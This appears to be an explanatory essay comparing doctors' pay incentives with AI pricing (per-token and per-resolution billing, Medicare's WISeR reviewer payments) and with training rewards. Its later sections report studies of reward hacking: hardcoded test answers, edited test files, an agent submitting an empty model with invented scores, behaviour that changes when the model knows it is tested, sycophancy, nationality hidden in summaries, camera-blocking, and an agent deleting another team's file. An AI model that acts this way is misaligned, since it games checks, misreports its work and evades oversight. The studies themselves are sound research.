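A provider that switches from charging per token to charging per character can keep its average margin by multiplying its old price by the average number of tokens per character. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens and a token averages four characters. The new price is $2.50 per million characters. An answer of 4,000 characters then costs one cent, whether the provider reports 1,000 tokens or 2,000. Under per-token pricing, reporting 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 would have doubled the bill.

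When a provider charges per character, its costs still depend on tokens, so its margin varies between answers. For the same small model, between 92 and 94 percent of answers would remain profitable. The unprofitable ones had fewer characters per token than average, as answers to prompts in languages other than English often do. A provider might therefore prefer to avoid customers whose prompts tend to produce such answers, much as a capitated practice has a reason to avoid expensive patients. Charging per character prevents one kind of overcharging, but as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't stop a provider from making its model more long-winded, so the incentive to overtreat remains.

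It also depends on the customer seeing the text. Many newer models first produce a long chain of reasoning, which the provider charges for but hides or only summarises. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens behind an answer of about 330. The customer can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, and can't easily tell whether a tenth of it would have been enough. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds the risk of "call inflation" in services built on AI agents, where the hidden work includes the agents' calls.

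An outside auditor might help. *CoIn* (2025) proposes one that would check hidden tokens without revealing them to the customer, and reports detecting inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found that such audits cannot guarantee an accurate count when the provider controls the evidence. Insurers have a similar difficulty when they review an operation from the surgeon's own file. A business that buys tokens has one advantage over a patient, since it can send the same question to several providers and compare the answers and bills.

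### Paying per resolved case

Some sellers charge for results instead. The software company Intercom sells an AI customer-service agent called Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a business pays $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, no matter how many questions it answers. Intercom therefore earns nothing extra when Fin gives longer replies.

It is difficult to decide when a case is resolved. Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up after an answer therefore costs the business the same $0.99 as a satisfied one. When a business uses Fin with another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as a resolution.

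Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop. Fin solves the problems of 500, another 200 give up without saying so, and 300 ask for a person. The shop pays for 700 resolutions, or $693, which is $1.39 for each problem solved. Improving Fin to help half of the customers who now give up would earn Intercom nothing more from this shop in the short run.

Intercom charges nothing when a customer asks for a person and Fin passes the case on in the ordinary way, so Intercom gains if fewer customers ask. It can also gain when Fin guesses at an answer instead of asking a clarifying question, because if the customer doesn't reply, the business pays for the guess but not for the question. Other rules work against these incentives. By default, Fin hands customers over without charge when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But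 if the customer telephones the business instead, the case may still count as resolved.

Zendesk, a competitor, complains that many vendors count abandoned chats as successes. Its own system adds a step in which a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the agent resolved the request, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. This should catch some cases in which the customer gave up, but the seller runs both the agent and the model that checks it. The text of a chat also can't show whether a promised refund arrived.

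The business can read the conversations it paid for, but it may not object to those in which the customer simply stopped replying. When a customer gives up, the business saves the wages of the employee who would have taken the call, so the seller and the buyer can both gain in the short run from a bad answer. An insurer and a capitated practice can likewise both gain from too little care. In both cases, the person who needed help did not agree the price.

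Stricter checks would not remove every problem. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* notes that when quality is judged with error, a provider may pay for a good model and still get a bad mark, so it may invest too little. Luck limits the best bonus for doctors for a similar reason. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers customers who can cancel at any time. Under some common performance contracts, a customer who leaves after the first failure pays nothing, so a provider that expects this has no reason to pay for a better model.

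### AI companies and medical bills

In medicine, AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the record. Under fee-for-service, a fuller record can justify a higher payment. The higher bill is accurate if the tool records a discussion of the patient's diabetes that the doctor would once have left out of her notes, but it is upcoding if the tool records an examination that never took place. Claims data would show the same increase in either case, as they did when American hospitals began to record more complications. An auditor with a recording of the visit could tell the two apart by comparing it with the note. The company that sells the tool has less reason to check, because a clinic will pay more for software that raises its income.

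Medicare has given other AI companies the opposite incentive. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states, with one company reviewing requests in each. A doctor can ask the company to approve a covered service in advance, or provide the service and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, counts 41 covered services, including steroid injections, back and neck surgery, and skin substitutes for wounds. Spending on some of them varies widely between states. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, Medicare spent $143 per person on skin substitutes in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma.

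The companies earn money when they refuse. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, bases the payment for a refused request on the service's usual cost in the area. It reduces this by the share of claims that Medicare already refused as unnecessary in 2025, pays the company 25 percent of the rest, and adjusts the result for the quality of its reviews. Suppose a procedure usually costs Medicare $4,000, Medicare already refused 10 percent of claims for it, and the quality score changes nothing. A refusal then earns the company

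$4,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $900

An approval earns it nothing.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions and may pay less to companies that make inaccurate or late ones. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company loses its payment if it approves the request on resubmission within 120 days or if a later appeal succeeds. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent of them approved can earn an exemption from review.

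These safeguards work best when doctors try again after a refusal. If a third of doctors drop a request after a wrongful refusal, each such refusal in the example still earns $300 on average, before the cost of dealing with the doctors who try again. The risk of a lower quality score or removal from the programme may outweigh that gain, but only if CMS's audits find enough mistakes.

The services on the list became less common. Levin-Scherz summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in October 2026, which compared the six states with others over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Services outside the programme did not change significantly, so doctors don't seem to have made up their lost income elsewhere, unlike the eye doctors who did so after Medicare cut its cataract fee. The data included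 patients who were not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study doesn't establish that the missing care was useless, and some procedures may only have been delayed. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusal. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, relays doctors' and patients' accounts of errors and delays. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, adds reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages of government records that Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain. Such reports are good evidence that harm occurred in some cases, but they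 can't show how common it was.

The results also don't show whether paying for refusals made a difference. Having to ask for approval might have led doctors to cut the same services by as much even if reviewers had been paid a flat fee. A flat fee would also have removed the reviewers' reason to refuse good requests, though it would have rewarded hurried reviews. Under the present scheme, the doctor earns money if the procedure goes ahead and the reviewer earns money if it doesn't, and if they disagree, the patient still can't judge who is right.

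In December 2025, CMS announced ACCESS, another Medicare programme, to pay for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. Full payment depends on patients' measured results, rather than on services or refusals. The programme is too new to have shown whether patients benefit. British family doctors' experience with bonuses suggests checking who takes the readings. The choice of patients also matters, because people who join after an unusually high reading will tend to have a lower one next time, even if the software does not help them.

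## Rewarding AI systems in training per step or per outcome

Customers pay an AI company per token or per resolved case, but the model gets none of the money. Its behaviour depends on a different kind of reward, a number that the developer calculates during training.

A fee gives doctors a reason to use their existing skills, habits and conscience differently, whereas a training reward changes the model's habits themselves. In one version of the method in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem, then trained it to imitate those with the right final answer. The reward only determined which of its own solutions the model would learn to produce more often, without giving it anything in return for a right answer, and the habit remained after training.

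Such habits can spread to other tasks. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that caused only minor harm. Its cheating rate then rose from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where cheating meant causing significant harm. GPT-4.1 learned from examples instead of rewards, but Uesato and colleagues also used their reward to choose examples for their model to imitate.

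### One program, two rewards

Suppose a developer is training a model to write a program that gives the number of days in any month. An outcome reward is a training signal based only on the final result, such as one point if the finished program passes a set of tests. A process reward is a signal based on how an evaluator judges each step. The model might earn one point for noticing leap years, another for handling them correctly and a third for testing the program before submitting it.

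Outcome rewards and process rewards can both lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If a program that should find the number of days in a month is tested only on January 2023, April 2023 and February 2024, it can pass by storing the answers 31, 30 and 29. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programming agents, looks for this trick and for agents that edit the test files. A process reward may teach the model to write steps that only look careful, such as announcing a check that it never carries out.

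An outcome reward also gives little guidance about which step went wrong. If a mistake in the third of 40 steps ruins the program, all 40 steps get a reward of zero. A process reward can penalize the third step specifically, but somebody has to judge the steps.

Researchers disagree about whether process rewards, which are given per step, are easier to hack than outcome rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process rewards as harder to hack, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they are easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly. Much depends on the checker. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the check is trustworthy, as it usually is for a sum with one right answer. For individual steps, the checker is often another trained model, which can be biased or fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes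 checking steps with fixed rules instead, but this works only where someone can write down what a valid step looks like.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using school maths problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5 percent of them wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions step by step got 22.3 percent wrong. The methods differed more in the reasoning behind right answers. When training rewarded only the final answer and a second model picked the best solution, that reasoning contained a mistake in at least 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. These figures are rough because the people who checked the reasoning often disagreed. The 12.4 percent would be 22.8 if one checker's objection were enough to count as a mistake, and 2.1 if both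 had to object.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) compared models that judge solutions to maths problems, rather than training the models that solve them. Each judge picked the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Judges trained on the correctness of each step picked correct solutions more often than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data tested.

Recent studies mostly find that feedback on steps helps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that agents trained to analyse data did better with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone. Under outcome rewards, the agents' attempts soon became too alike and the agents stopped improving. However, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding a judge only for predicting whether the final answer is right can also teach it to check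 the steps. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues had found that their judges trained on final answers agreed more closely with human ratings of the steps than with the final-answer labels they had learned from.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained one small model on school maths problems under five rewards. The table shows four of the rewards, and its last two columns come from only 45 problems.

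| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the model solution, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Rewarding steps produced the most correct answers, but the reasoning was long and often inconsistent. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning as more valid and closer to the right length, which contradicts these figures. A mix with only 10 percent weight on steps did worse than outcome rewards alone, at 49.3 percent, so mixing the two does not reliably combine their advantages, just as it does not in doctors' pay.

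The reward was the share of steps that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for answers more than one and a half times its length. Suppose the reference solution has four steps and the model also writes four, three of them correct, for a score of 0.75. If it repeats two of the correct steps and the checker counts them again, it scores five out of six, or 0.83, and avoids the penalty. Palandye and colleagues observed duplicated steps, and they warn that rewarding each correct step can encourage a model to produce too many. This closely resembles fee-for-service payment, though the comparison is an inference.

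### Rewards for riding in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

Klassen (2016) gives a simpler example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on how to avoid this. A rider loses one point for each of three stretches of road and earns 100 points for reaching the goal, so the direct ride earns 97 points. If the trainer adds three points for each stretch ridden towards the goal, a stretch forward earns two points and a stretch back still loses one. Riding a stretch forward and back then earns one point, so the rider can collect more points by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

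The lecture explains a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising it is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with the goal also at 9. A stretch forward still earns three extra points, but a stretch back now loses three. These cancel, so a round trip loses two points, as it did before the trainer added any extra reward.

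Over a whole ride, the potentials in between cancel out and leave

Φ(end) − Φ(start) = 9 − 0 = 9

Every route to the goal gets the same nine extra points, so the best route is still the best. A discount factor below 1 complicates the sum but does not change which route is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest in some environments.

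Medical fees can also reward repeated cycles. Before Medicare penalised readmissions, a hospital could be paid again when a discharged patient came back. Under the potential method, a payer might give a knee clinic $300 when a bad knee becomes a fair one and take the $300 back if the knee gets worse again. The clinic could not profit from the cycle, but the payer would have to measure the condition of knees reliably, which is the usual difficulty with paying for results. This application to medicine is an inference.

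*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* extends the guarantee too far, to process rewards in general. A judge that gives 0.9 points for every sound step awards 2.7 points to an answer with three sound steps and 9 to one with ten. Those points are not differences in potential, and they favour the longer answer even if both are right. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states a more general condition, that whatever earns the most process reward must also produce the best outcome. If two actions earn the same reward, the model may still settle on the worse one.

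The guarantee also means that any fault in the original outcome reward remains. If the program with three stored answers earns full marks for the least work, adding potentials will not make a program that computes its answers the better choice.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results published in December.

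| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four models with openly published weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, for instance), but they can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

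These rates do not show what caused the cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, offers some evidence by comparing two older models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base. The model trained mainly by reward cheated in 13.9 percent of runs, and the other cheated in 0.6 percent. This suggests that reward training encouraged cheating, but the models also differed in the rest of their later training.

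In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking program, saw that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty file in the model's place, along with invented scores. Making such tricks harder, for example by hiding the grader's files, reduced cheating by 87.7 percent without making the agents less successful, and few checks on doctors have worked as well.

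Agents also learn from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33 percent cheated, but among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, perhaps because they learned from it that a shortcut existed.

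Low cheating rates in tests may overstate how honest a model is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on one task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent after a researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative.

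Detection is also imperfect. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating may miss some cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that it is often unclear what counts as cheating. Some agents wrongly assumed that they had been given the answers to a programming contest. An agent that uses information it believes is permitted resembles the surgeon who sincerely believes in needless operations.

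### Approval and flattery

Many tasks have no automated test, so developers often ask people which answers they prefer and reward the model accordingly. Models trained this way can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) treats this as reward hacking, because human approval is an imperfect measure of a good answer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users state 100 beliefs, 20 of them false. They approve of 90 percent of the answers that agree with them and 60 percent of those that correct them. An honest model agrees with the 80 true beliefs, corrects the 20 false ones, and gets approval 84 times. A model that always agrees gets approval 90 times. Training on approval would therefore favour the model that always agrees, even though users often appreciate a correction.

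Flattery is also a problem of credence goods, since a user who could tell which answers were true would have less reason to approve of false ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe a proposal to show the people giving approval a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the advice. This might expose flattery, but it brings outcomes back into the reward, which they argue carries its own danger.

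### Rewarding a step for its foreseen value

Flattery takes a single answer, but other hacks take several steps, with an early action that sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, encourages this because it values an action by its own reward plus all those that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Farquhar and colleagues propose training each step on its own. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards a step with

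immediate reward + approval

Here, approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer. Training gives it no incentive to set up a trick that would increase its reward later.

The researchers tried this with a model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for writing correct tests in the first step and for passing them in the second. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, often all with the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the base model was already good at programming, and the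 researchers had told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In another test, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. After training with MONA, nationality did not affect the decision.

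A third test used a grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one of the two boxes and then score with both. The agent lost 0.01 points per move, so blocking the camera raised its score unless doing so took at least 100 extra moves. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not.

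The approval could be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as it came from judgement rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used its score as approval, the hidden nationality returned. Many recent process rewards may have the same problem. Several of those described in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) estimate the chance of eventual success, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that for agents there is often no other way to tell whether a single action was right. Such a reward favours any step that makes measured success more likely, including a step towards cheating.

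MONA resembles the reviews that Currie and colleagues recommend for doctors, which judge a decision by what the doctor knew at the time, though this parallel is also an inference. Both methods depend on how well the reviewer understands the decision. MONA would discourage a brilliant plan that the overseer could not follow, and it does not prevent flattery or other one-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

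### How far the comparison with doctors goes

The studies of AI training show that rewarding steps can lengthen answers and that rewarding approval can produce flattery. Applying the economics of doctors' pay to these results is an inference, and some parts of the economics fit better than others.

Fee gaps have a close parallel in AI training. Palandye and colleagues' method compares several answers to the same question and favours those with above-average rewards, so only differences between rewards matter. But equal rewards do not produce honesty. If an honest program and a cheating one both earn full marks, which one the model writes depends on its existing habits, whereas economists assume that a doctor with equal margins will tell the truth. A gap may also have more effect in training than in medicine, where it changes advice mainly in close cases, because a small but consistent gap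 can build up into a strong habit over many rounds of training.

Luck also affects rewards in AI training, but it is less of a problem there. An AI system can be rewarded for a right answer it reached by faulty reasoning, just as a doctor can be rewarded for a knee that got better on its own. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, luck limits the size of the best bonus because the doctor dislikes an uncertain income. An AI system has no income, and its developer can average out luck by collecting more attempts. If the system solves a problem half the time, its measured success rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four attempts and about 5 with 96. More attempts do not help if the test accepts wrong programs.

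MONA's coding task resembles the multitasking problem, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from another. The reward depended on whether the model's tests were correct but not on whether they were thorough, and ordinary training made them less thorough. A doctor may neglect unmeasured work because she is short of time, whereas the model gained directly from writing easy tests because they made its next task easier.

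A model that may decline to answer can avoid hard problems, much as a clinic can avoid difficult patients. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the best error rate fell from about 13 percent to 2.7 percent when the model could skip 30 percent of the problems. Skipping is useful if the model skips problems it would get wrong, but a badly set reward can make it too cautious. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and declining earns zero, the model should answer only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of being right. The developer normally chooses the training problems, though, so a model has fewer ways than a clinic to avoid difficult cases.

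The income effect, which can lead a poorer obstetrician to recommend more caesareans, has no direct equivalent in AI training. Halving every reward does not make a model poorer, and the best policy stays the same. Many developers also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Halving the rewards gives that penalty more relative weight, so training may push the model less strongly towards high rewards, the opposite of what the income effect predicts for the doctor. Researchers therefore cannot use a fall in income to detect inducement in a model. Unlike with an obstetrician, though, they can train a model from the same starting point under five different rewards.

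The most important difference between doctors and AI models is conscience. Economists treat a doctor's dislike of giving bad advice as a restraint on the effect of the fee, and assume it stays fixed when the fee changes. Training can weaken whatever restraint an AI model has, as it did with GPT-4.1, but it can also build restraint in. In the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Fable 5.2's drop from 34 to 7 percent suggests that this training has not fully succeeded. Doctors' consciences are not completely fixed either, since their beliefs can change with their income over a career.

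McGuire's definition of inducement also depends on what the doctor believes, and it is harder to tell what a model believes. In 72 percent of the cheating episodes that Thaman found, the model explained the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem. That explanation might be an excuse, or it might reflect the only view the model had.

Doctors and hospitals can refuse a contract, as many hospitals did when Medicare's joint-replacement scheme became voluntary. A payer therefore has to offer enough fixed pay to attract them, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. A model cannot refuse its training, so a developer needs no fixed payment and need not consider which models will accept. But the developer also lacks a source of information, because when doctors turn down a contract, the payer may learn that its terms are bad for them or their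 patients.
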